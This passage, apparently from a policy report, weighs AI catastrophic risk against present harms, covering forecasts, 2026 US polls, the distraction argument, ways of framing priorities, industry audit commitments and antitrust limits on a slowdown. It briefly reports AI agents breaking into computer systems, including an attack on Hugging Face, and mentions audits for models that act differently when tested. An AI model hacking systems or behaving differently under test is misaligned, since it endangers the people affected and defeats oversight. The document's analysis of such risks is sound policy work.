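Participants in forecasting tournaments estimate the probability of precisely defined events, and many have a record of accurate predictions. The Delphi researchers report that the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 is 0.01 to 0.35 percent in tournament forecasts. The experts' estimate of 16.6 percent for competitive dynamics alone is at least 47 times as high.

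Some of the difference comes from definitions. One of the tournaments counted an event as a catastrophe only if it killed about 800 million people, rather than a million, and it did not count financial losses. The two sets of numbers could therefore, in principle, both be right. Program B also needs a much smaller cut in probability to be worthwhile if the catastrophe would kill 800 million people. If the risk is 0.35 percent, the program has to remove less than a five-hundredth of it, and if the risk is 0.01 percent, about an eighteenth.

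The results also depend on who took part. Experts who study AI risk may have entered the field because they were worried, and some of the panel had nominated themselves. Of the 826 invitees the researchers could track, 163 completed the survey. The researchers acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters, who have exceptional forecasting records.

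The researchers also write that their results agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". This is a loose standard, since estimates of 10 percent and 1 percent would meet it. They support the comparison with a Metaculus question about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. A thousand deaths is a far lower threshold than a million.

Superforecasters have made mistakes about AI too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked predictions of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023 and found that both AI experts and superforecasters had expected too little progress, with superforecasters furthest off. By the second year, machine-learning researchers' predictions had improved, but superforecasters' were still too low. This makes their low estimates of catastrophe only somewhat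 less reassuring, because AI can improve faster than expected without causing a catastrophe.

The Delphi results are best understood as the beliefs of worried specialists, and the tournament results as evidence that careful outsiders see much less danger. A government unsure which group to trust could check whether its decision depends on which estimate it uses. Inspecting the most advanced models may be worthwhile under either estimate, but a long pause would be much harder to justify at a risk of 0.01 percent than at 20 percent.

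### What Americans told pollsters in autumn 2026

Pollsters asked Americans about catastrophic risk several times in September 2026, soon after the heads of the leading AI companies had called for a slowdown. The main results come from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Politico poll reported in Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), and an AP-NORC poll summarized in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).

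| Source | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 25% little or not at all |
| Anadolu Agency, on the Politico poll | How great is the risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity? | 17% "almost certain", 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Labow, on the AP-NORC poll | Is AI developing too fast in the United States? | 64% too fast, about a quarter at the right pace, 8% too slow |

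A person can be somewhat concerned about a danger that has a 1 percent chance of happening, just as most people who buy fire insurance do not expect a fire. These answers therefore do not mean that 73 percent of Americans expect AI to end humanity. The Politico question was closer to a question about probability, and only 17 percent chose "almost certain".

Wording also affects what people seem to want done, and support for a halt seems to shrink when people can choose something milder. In the Politico poll, 48 percent said AI was good enough and developers should pause, while 31 percent wanted development to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30 percent wanted companies to stop building powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development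 but not stop it.

How pollsters recruit people also affects the results. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that recruited people at random, leaving out online panels that anyone can join. In one poll that used such an open panel, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, 3 percent did. AP-NORC also recruits its panel at random. The Politico poll was online, and if its participants signed themselves up, its exact percentages deserve more caution.

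All five of Roser's surveys nevertheless found more people negative than positive about AI. In the Pew survey from June, 52 percent were more concerned than excited and 9 percent were more excited than concerned, a ratio of nearly six to one, up from about two to one in 2021. In an earlier survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 40 percent expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, but only 31 percent expected a negative effect on their own lives.

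Fear of extinction has also become more partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about it in 2023. The share has since risen to 61 percent among liberals but has barely changed among conservatives, at 44 percent. Both groups have seen the same technical progress, so political loyalties probably explain part of the change.

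The polls can help show which trade-offs people would accept, but not how likely a catastrophe is, because most respondents have no special knowledge of the subject. For example, 86 percent told Quinnipiac that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Respondents were also more worried about people using AI to harm humanity (52 percent) than about AI agents doing so on their own (33 percent). This suggests that many would support work to prevent misuse before work to prevent an AI takeover.

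The public does not appear to think that addressing present harms means neglecting possible catastrophes. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Slightly under half said it of competing with China. But respondents did not have to choose between these goals, as a government with a limited budget must. Experiments at the University of Zurich tested more directly whether warnings about catastrophe make people care less about present harms.

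## Whether concern about catastrophe distracts from present harms

The distraction argument is the claim that attention to existential risk takes attention or resources away from present harms. Kate Crawford made it in 2016, and it returned in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and the executives' calls for a slowdown made human extinction a leading news story. The full argument has four premises:

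1. Attention, money and legislative time are limited.
2. Talk of existential risk takes a substantial share of them.
3. Without such talk, that share would go to present harms.
4. The loss to work on present harms outweighs any gain from work on existential risk.

A legislative committee's limited time does not by itself show that concern about catastrophe reduces work on present harms. Suppose a committee on technology has 100 hours a year, and alarm about superintelligence leads it to spend 30 of them on that subject. If it would otherwise have spent all 30 on chatbots and hiring tools, work on present harms loses 30 hours. If it would have spent 20 of them on broadband, the loss is only 10. The alarm might also lead members to think that AI in general deserves more time. If, in the second case, they then move another 15 hours from broadband to chatbots, work on present harms gains 5 hours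 overall.

### What the critics say

The 2023 Nature editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* is probably the best-known version of the argument that concern about catastrophe distracts from present harms. The AI Now Institute's extract contains two objections. The first is that the idea of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build and control it, which helps technology companies attract investment and resist regulation. The second is that executives and technologists dominate the debate while other communities are left out. If the first objection is right, warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms and also contribute to some of them by intensifying the AI race.

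Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, calls talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". Lennard leaves open whether tech executives believe their warnings, but finds the timing suspicious because the warnings came as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centers and some schools were banning AI. However, the warnings also followed a summer in which AI agents broke into real computer systems, which is another explanation for their timing.

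Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, makes a more moderate case in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026). He thinks people should "obviously" worry about an apocalypse, but fears that they will stop talking about effects of AI that are already on the way. He wants governments to encourage employers to use AI to help workers rather than replace them, and worries about the damage AI is doing to schools. His argument is harder to dismiss because it would hold even if the danger of extinction were real and everyone who warned of it were sincere.

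Noema's 2023 essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* gives one possible reason for such crowding out. Institutions have limited attention, and people take cues from one another about what deserves it, so a topic that many people are discussing attracts more discussion. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, adds that reporters showed little interest in where the claims of Coxon and other researchers came from, and assumed that the people who build AI must know best.

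### Whether AI companies profit from talk of extinction

Many critics also believe that companies profit from these warnings. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that a sincere warning can still work as advertising, "intentional or not". A technology that could end civilization sounds powerful enough to justify the share prices Anthropic and OpenAI hope to get. But Serazio offers little evidence that fear sells. He has studied more than seventy television commercials for AI, and the themes he describes include empowerment and efficiency. Lennard, who also raises the possibility of hype, mentions that AI stocks fell during the latest round of warnings.

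Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that many people with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without company ties, over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares by resigning. This is good evidence that companies did not invent the fear to make money, but it does not refute Serazio, since a company can benefit from a fear it honestly shares.

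Neither side's evidence shows whether warnings of catastrophe displace action on present harms. Companies could profit from talk of extinction while legislators continued to regulate chatbots, and an honest warning from an academic with no financial interest could draw legislators' attention away from chatbots.

### Three experiments with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested whether reading about extinction makes people less concerned about present harms. The experiments had 10,800 participants in total, and their hypotheses were registered in advance. The first had 3,000 American participants in February 2024, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third had 4,800 Americans in June.

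Three groups of participants read five headlines with short opening texts, each on one topic: AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A fourth group, the control, read none. To keep the tone consistent across topics, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened. Not every experiment included every question.

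The headlines about existential risk made people more concerned about it, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The next table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of present harms.

| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
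| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

P is the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when P is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies. With so many tests, some results will look significant by chance, so they also report P values adjusted for this.

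Six of the seven changes are increases, although only the first is significant after adjustment. The exception is the second study's fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of present harms. This fall was clearly significant before adjustment and narrowly missed the threshold afterwards, so it is some evidence of distraction. The third study, a replication with more participants, found a small, insignificant increase instead. However, none of its participants were British, so an effect that occurs only in Britain remains possible.

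The title's claim that such narratives "do not distract" is stronger than the results justify. In the article itself, Hoes and Gilardi more accurately report no consistent evidence of distraction. They also found that participants thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, even just after reading about existential risk.

Even a clear result would be weak evidence about budgets or laws. Participants read five headlines and answered questions soon afterwards, while the public debate of autumn 2026 went on for weeks. They could also rate every danger highly, whereas a legislature can't spend the same hour on two bills. Participants in the first two studies did rank outcomes, which is closer to a real choice, but the article's conclusion is based on the ratings.

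The comparison with the control group also leaves out one way that distraction could happen. A newspaper that gives its front page to extinction has less room for a story about biased hiring tools. In the experiment, reading about extinction did not displace other news, because the control group read no headlines.

### What happened to money and policy after 2023

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed reply to the distraction argument. It identifies four ways talk of existential risk could distract people: it could draw investment into AI, let executives dominate policy debates, let companies steer public discussion toward the future, and turn legislators' attention to AI that does not exist yet.

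Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that talk of catastrophe has had these effects. The release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise in investment, and probably for the rise in fear. Executives in many industries have long influenced policy through their money and power, and they usually play down the dangers of their products, as tobacco companies did. One of the researchers, Risto Uuk, is affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in the answer, but readers can check most of the evidence.

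Much of that evidence concerns 2023, when an open letter called for a pause in AI development and hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement on extinction. Present harms still received attention over the following months, when work on them might have suffered if the distraction argument were right. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud and job losses. Funders also kept supporting the critics of present AI. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. That was nearly four times as much per year as its 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. In November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms.

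Swoboda and colleagues cite a review of Google searches that found interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown. The review also estimated how interest in existential risk affected other searches, after allowing for interest in AI generally, and most of the effects were close to zero. Interest in existential risk seemed to increase searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and reduce searches for copyright, though copyright covers far more than AI.

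The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 is better evidence for the critics. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues answer that international meetings naturally focus on global dangers, just as climate summits pay little attention to local air pollution.

These trends show that work on present harms did not collapse, but they can't show how much it would have grown without the talk of extinction. ChatGPT increased interest in nearly everything to do with AI. If funding for work on bias rose by 50 percent but would have risen by 80 percent without that talk, the work lost funding it would otherwise have received, even though the total rose. Foundations also take months to award a grant, so some of the 2023 decisions may have been well under way before the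 alarm began.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that concern about catastrophe could cause "some" distraction from present harms. For example, removing bias and abuse from training data may do little to prevent a takeover by misaligned AI. In 2025, they also found limited evidence that companies framed public debate around future risks. That conclusion is harder to defend after September 2026, when the heads of the leading companies did so together.

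### Congress after the alarm of September 2026

The alarm quickly reached the US Congress. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse) relays a September 10 report that three senators were negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill, largely because of Coxon's resignation. Within days, Senator John Kennedy was preparing a bill for an AI "kill switch", Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Senator Josh Hawley had his own safety bill, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). So talk of catastrophe seems to have taken up some legislators' time.

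It is much less clear that this time would have gone to present harms. Members of Congress can introduce as many bills as they like, and they had introduced dozens on AI by mid-September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Time for debates and votes is scarcer, but the safety bills used little of it. Stanciuc found no timetable for a vote on any of the three, and Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

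The measure closest to passing dealt with a present harm. In late September, the only action on AI that Congress could plausibly take before the election was a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026). Congress had been slow before the alarm too, so distraction may not explain the measure's weakness. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

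Some government work also addresses both kinds of risk. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating whether AI companies had broken consumer protection law. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in October the agency demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security incidents. The documents could help protect today's customers and show how well the companies control their most advanced models.

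Governments elsewhere acted on both catastrophic risks and present harms in September. Twenty governments and the European Union adopted a call for control of frontier AI models. The European Commission also proposed a minimum age of 15 for social networking accounts, and Britain announced a law requiring devices to block nude images for children (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026, *Global Digital Policy Roundup*). Officials had presumably been preparing these child-safety measures for months, so the measures show only that alarm about catastrophe did not prevent work on present harms.

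### What candidates talked about in the midterm campaign

Fear of extinction has probably not taken over American politics, since candidates talked about data centers in their advertisements instead. Campaigns and outside groups spent $173 million on ads about data centers during the general election, and almost all of the ads were negative, according to *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026). Democrats paid for $140 million of this and Republicans for $28 million. The firm that tracked the spending could not identify any ad openly in favor of data centers.

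Data centers were already a campaign issue before Coxon resigned. NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) counted more than $45 million in spending on ads about them from January to August, split almost equally between the parties. The two totals show that the alarm did not drive the subject out of the campaign, but they can't show how fast spending grew because NPR's figure covers only races for governor, the House and the Senate.

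Candidates also discussed other present harms. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, lists job losses, rising utility bills and children's use of chatbots as the main AI concerns that both parties campaigned on, and does not list extinction among them.

Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) also counted ads, and found some on "tech accountability" in 136 races for Congress and governor. The most common themes were the cost of living and corruption, although some candidates warned of AI's dangers. But Tech Oversight searched for terms such as "data center", "Big Tech" and "kids online", so it could have missed ads about superintelligence that used none of them. Tech Oversight is also an advocacy group that wants Democrats to campaign against technology companies, so it has a reason to emphasize how many did.

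Advertising shows what campaigns thought would win votes, which may differ from what legislators later spend time on. It also shows that some present harms get far more attention than others. Discrimination by hiring software, a central concern of AI ethics, is missing from WilmerHale's list of campaign issues. The firm expects the new Congress to ask about bias in AI, but especially bias that matches the views of foreign governments, which is a different problem from discrimination in hiring. Concern about electricity bills may therefore have drawn more attention away from discrimination than concern about extinction did.

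Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and their announced plans again combine present harms with catastrophic risks. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks promised investigations of AI companies, data centers, chips and surveillance, among other subjects. WilmerHale also expects legislators to examine how developers test their models before release. The hours that committees spend on each subject in 2027 will be better evidence than the speeches and ads of 2026 of whether concern about catastrophe distracts from present harms.

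### The reverse charge

Concern about present harms can also distract from catastrophe. Victims of present harms can vote, sue and speak to reporters, but a future catastrophe has no victims yet, so politicians who want to win the next election might spend too little on preventing one. Price opposes neglecting either kind of risk for the other, which he compares to tying one hand behind our back. But he thinks wrongly dismissing a catastrophe would be the worse mistake.

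Events in autumn 2026 offer some support for the reverse charge, that concern about present harms distracts from catastrophe. Campaigns spent heavily on the issue of data centers, and Congress was closer to acting on electricity costs than on loss of control. But this doesn't show that concern about electricity held back action on loss of control. Republican senators could have blocked the safety bills because they opposed regulation, whether or not anyone was worried about electricity.

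California offers a partial example. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one about catastrophic risk from the largest models. According to Swoboda and colleagues, he argued that the bill's focus on large models overlooked the dangers of smaller, specialized ones. Concern about other risks was one of his stated reasons for rejecting the bill. He also feared that it would burden the state's AI companies, and might have vetoed it for that reason alone.

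Both charges are weaker where one measure reduces both kinds of risk. One of the bills that Saxena describes would require developers of advanced AI to be more transparent, report incidents and accept outside audits. An auditor could check for biased answers and for signs that a model behaves differently when its input looks like a test. The auditor would still have to divide time between the two tasks, but the legislature would need to pass only one law.

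### Which premises have evidence behind them

Attention, money and legislative time are limited, though the amounts available for AI can grow when people are worried. The share that goes to existential risk varies by setting. In September 2026, existential risk dominated the American debate on technology policy but seems to have had only a small place in campaign advertising.

The least settled factual question is whether that share would otherwise have gone to present harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested this for attitudes and found no consistent effect. For money and laws, there are only trends, which can't show what would have happened without the alarm. Researchers could get closer by comparing state legislatures. It would be evidence of distraction if hearings on chatbots and hiring software fell after September 2026 in states where the local media had covered Coxon's warning heavily, but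 not in similar states where it had received little coverage. Foundations could help by disclosing whether their new grants for preventing catastrophes came from their budgets for AI ethics or from unrelated programs.

No study of attention can test the premise that the loss outweighs the gain. Whether it does depends mostly on tractability, as it did for Programs A and B, and the experiments, grants and advertisements provide no evidence about tractability.

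## Ways of framing the priorities, tested on three policies

Legislators have to set an agenda even when they can't tell how much a program would reduce a risk, and their choices depend partly on how people have described the problem. A framing is a choice of what to group together, what to compare and what to leave out. Suppose a committee receives complaints about a chatbot that deepened a teenager's despair, a hiring tool that rejects black applicants, an AI agent that broke into a hospital's computers, and a developer that skipped its safety tests. A member who sorts the complaints by when the harm occurs sees three present harms and one warning about the future. A member who thinks about rivalry with China may see the skipped tests as necessary for staying ahead. A member who looks for causes might group the chatbot with the skipped tests, because fear of a competitor may have caused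 both, and leave out the hiring tool. These members would call different witnesses even though they have the same facts.

Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, recommend separating the evaluation of particular risks from the politics of risk. Evaluation includes estimating how likely a cyberattack is to shut down a hospital, while politics includes whether talk of cyberattacks helps a company win contracts or avoid regulation. Lennard's complaint that talk of extinction is convenient for executives is about politics, and it could be true whether the chance of extinction is 20 percent or zero.

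### Four tests for a framing

A framing can't settle how large a risk is, but it can make the question easier or harder to answer. A useful one should pass four tests:

- **It sorts hard cases.** AI-run cyberattacks, and surveillance that keeps a regime in power, fit neither "near-term" nor "long-term". A framing should help people decide what to do about them.
- **It does not assume the answer.** If a description of the problem already implies that one risk matters most, people who doubt this can't use it to discuss the matter.
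- **It shows who can act.** No state, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), so someone has to divide up the work.
- **It still guides action if forecasts prove wrong.** Superintelligence may arrive in 2029 or not this century, and a government has to choose its policies before it knows.

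### Present harms against future catastrophes

The usual framing sets present harms against possible catastrophes. Its merit is that it makes budget tradeoffs explicit. A government that can afford only one of Programs A and B has to choose, even if it describes them as two parts of one problem. The framing also keeps people like the Raines from being overlooked in a general category of "AI risk".

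The division into near-term and long-term priorities handles the hard cases badly, because the two terms combine four separate dimensions. It also suggests a conflict where there may be none. According to *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, the research directions, policies and collaborations that people choose now could shape long-term outcomes, while those who study present harms could learn from the forecasting of those who study long-term risks. Stix and Maas warn in *Bridging the gap* that a perceived division can become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Policymakers who watch experts quarrel may treat them as competing interest groups and give them all less weight.

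### A race to be won

According to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*, the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 describes winning the AI race as essential to national security and the economy. If coming second meant domination by a hostile state, no rule on chatbots could make up for it, and officials would be right to judge other policies by their effect on the lead. This framing also makes clear who should act, namely the developers and the agencies that control chip exports, power supplies and military purchases. It still leaves room for safety. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, quotes Amodei as saying that companies must work together to "win safely".

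Framing AI development as a race assumes from the start that being first is the goal, and it treats anything that slows a developer as a drawback. It leaves out harms that winning would not prevent, such as the winner losing control of its own AI. In a 2018 paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that the language of a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing, because it can push governments into a real race and encourage developers to cut corners on safety. By 2021, Stix and Maas had noticed public discussion shifting toward stories of competition and "arms races". The warning is plausible but hard to test, since governments may talk about a race because they are already in one.

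Nick Reese, a former official at the Department of Homeland Security, suggests judging AI the way people judge airlines, by whether planes arrive on time and do not crash (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). A government that did this could still want to be ahead, but it would not count a lead as a success if the technology kept causing disasters.

### People who want AI to benefit society

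Baum would group people by their goals for AI instead of dividing up the risks. "Societalists" want AI to benefit society, whether they worry about biased software or extinction. "Intellectualists" develop AI for its own sake, as a scientific achievement. Crawford had complained that fear of superintelligence distracts from AI's effects on society. Baum rewrote that complaint to fit the new division, replacing fear of superintelligence with "intellectual triumphalism" as the distraction.

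Baum regroups them because societalists have a good deal of work in common. They can persuade more researchers to care about the effects of their work, and Baum expects researchers who now think about the effects of self-driving cars to later do the same for far more powerful AI. They can study technical problems that matter at every level of capability, such as how to stop an AI system from causing unintended harm. They can also bring people who understand AI into government, where experience with today's systems would help officials deal with more dangerous ones.

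In 2026, however, hardly anyone in the industry admits to being an intellectualist. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, quotes OpenAI's mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity", and a similar statement from Anthropic. Zarkesh describes many of his former colleagues as sincerely wanting to help society and believing that this requires beating a less careful rival. Baum's division has no separate category for such researchers. It also does not settle the choice between Programs A and B. Baum accepts this, and expects societalists to resolve such disagreements as politicians do, by compromising and trading support.

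### The same measure for different reasons

Stix and Maas borrow from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement," in which people back the same measure for different reasons without settling which reasons are right. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as one example. Under this approach, no one has to change their mind about which risk matters most. It makes sense when a problem is urgent and the deeper disagreement will not end soon.

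People who disagree about which AI risks matter most could still support the same law limiting AI-made disinformation. One person may want the law because disinformation misleads voters today, while another fears that a society unable to agree on facts would cope badly with more dangerous AI. Stix and Maas expect similar agreements on military AI, on publishing research that others could misuse, and on tools that let authorities watch or manipulate citizens.

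They support the idea with three historical cases. Nanotechnology researchers quarreled publicly in the early 2000s, most famously in a 2003 debate between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley, and may have lost a chance to shape policy. In 1975, scientists and lawyers met at Asilomar in California and set shared standards for work with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, and their openness helped inform policymakers. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed defenses against ballistic missiles agreed on concrete goals and built ties with American officials and Soviet scientists. Their work helped lead to the 1972 treaty that limited such defenses.

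These cases suggest that experts who agree on a concrete goal can have influence. They are weaker evidence that people who support a goal for opposing reasons can do the same, because the opponents of missile defense also shared a theory of nuclear deterrence. Three selected cases also can't show how often united experts fail.

Stix and Maas describe several drawbacks of their proposal. An agreement may collapse when circumstances change, and it may end a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. If its drafters are careless, people may agree only on a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which commits nobody to anything. Stix and Maas therefore want agreements on specific measures, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests. But even a well-drafted agreement doesn't help with a measure that only one side wants.

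### Competition as the common cause

One can also group harms by what makes them worse. A developer with close rivals has less reason to take care, whether it is building a chatbot or a superintelligence. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, takes this view. Duball quotes him as saying that reducing the harms of AI requires legal liability, regulation and "fundamentally changing the race dynamics" behind unsafe decisions.

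According to a New York Times report that Duball also relays, OpenAI ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity in the months before its agents attacked Hugging Face. Executives reportedly called for faster testing in emails, and the testing then went ahead without adequate security checks. If this is right, haste contributed to an incident that was both a present harm and an early sign of loss of control. But Duball's account does not show that OpenAI was rushing because of a rival.

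This framing covers the cyberattack without having to classify it as near-term or long-term. It also shows who can change what companies gain by rushing, including legislators, courts and the companies themselves. Even if superintelligence never arrives, more careful releases would spare some people harm.

However, the framing can hide harms that have little to do with competition between developers, such as romance scams. It can also hide the benefits of competition, such as lower prices. If a government ended the race by letting one company take over the market, that company might become too powerful for anyone to restrain.

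The table gives rough judgments of how the five framings do on the four tests.

| Framing | Sorts hard cases | Leaves the answer open | Shows who can act | Survives wrong forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present against future | No | Partly | No | No |
| A race to be won | No | No | Yes | No |
| Benefit to society | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Same measure, different reasons | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
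| Competition as common cause | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |

Framings do better on these tests if people with different beliefs can share them. A shared framing is useful for making policy, but it isn't necessarily correct. If a hostile country were about to gain decisive power, people who talk about winning a race would be right about the most important thing, even though their framing fails three of the tests.

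### Outside audits and incident reporting

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement with the Trump administration. They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, take measures to stop models from hacking, and undergo assessments by outsiders and reviews by an independent board committee. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described it as a start.

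*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the companies accepted in December. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the five commitments do not include reporting incidents.

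An audit can cover both present harms and catastrophic risks, but the Accord emphasizes capabilities, alignment and hacking, which concern AI safety more than AI ethics. Auditors who keep to that list may never look at biased answers or at users who become dependent on a chatbot.

The access might turn out to be good. In September, Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators offices, badges and company laptops, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Altman said OpenAI would follow. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told Huamani and Chan that such audits are "company-controlled" until the companies settle and publish the measures. She also pointed out that developers still need scientifically valid ways to test their models.

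If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, a strict auditor may lose the contract to a lenient one, so auditors, like the companies, could end up in a race, competing to be lenient. A government could prevent this by assigning auditors to companies or by publishing what each auditor must test.

Incident reporting would help with a different problem, which is that developers repeat one another's mistakes. Suppose six developers each have a 20 percent chance this year of accidentally connecting a security test to the internet. If they don't warn one another, the expected number of accidents is 6 × 0.2 = 1.2. If the first company to make the mistake warns the others at once and they all correct their settings, at most one accident happens. Its probability is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74 percent, so the expected number falls from 1.2 to 0.74. Developers could also warn one another about a chatbot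 that fails to recognize despair.

If only one company reports its accidents, it reveals its weaknesses to customers and rivals, while the others can stay silent. A rule that applied to every developer would remove much of that disadvantage. The Accord does not cover Chinese developers or Amazon, so even a strict version of it would leave gaps.

### A coordinated slowdown

Amodei's September essay set out several possible international agreements, from most to least feasible. Huamani and Chan list them as a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses such as building biological weapons, tests before release, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a substantial limit on the overall pace of development. Altman supported slower progress but said pacing did not mean stopping.

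A slowdown could deprive people alive now of some of AI's benefits. Suppose a new medical model would prevent 1,000 deaths a month, and an agreement delays it by six months. The delay would lead to 6,000 deaths. To save as many lives in expectation, the agreement would have to make a catastrophe that kills a million people 0.6 percentage points less likely. The size of this tradeoff depends largely on what slows down. If the agreement slowed only research on self-improving AI and the medical model could go ahead, it might lead to almost no such deaths.

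The effect on present harms is also mixed. Companies would have more time to test new models and less reason to rush orders for chips. But a slowdown would not fix a chatbot that people already use. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks the necessary cooperation among companies and governments is "highly unrealistic". She would rather hold companies responsible for the risks they create, or limit the electricity and water available to data centers.

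American companies that agreed to slow down might also break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a central antitrust statute, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, whatever their benefits. They judge most others by weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. The Department of Justice, the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and private parties can all sue.

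Felstead considers how a court might treat a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and the other developers pause work on similar models. They resume only after an investigation and adequate precautions. The legal danger depends on what makes them pause:

| Version | Why companies pause | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
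|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each decides alone, perhaps under public pressure | Little |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among the companies | Considerable, because a court may see it as a restriction of output |
| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with the same auditor | Uncertain, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation | None |

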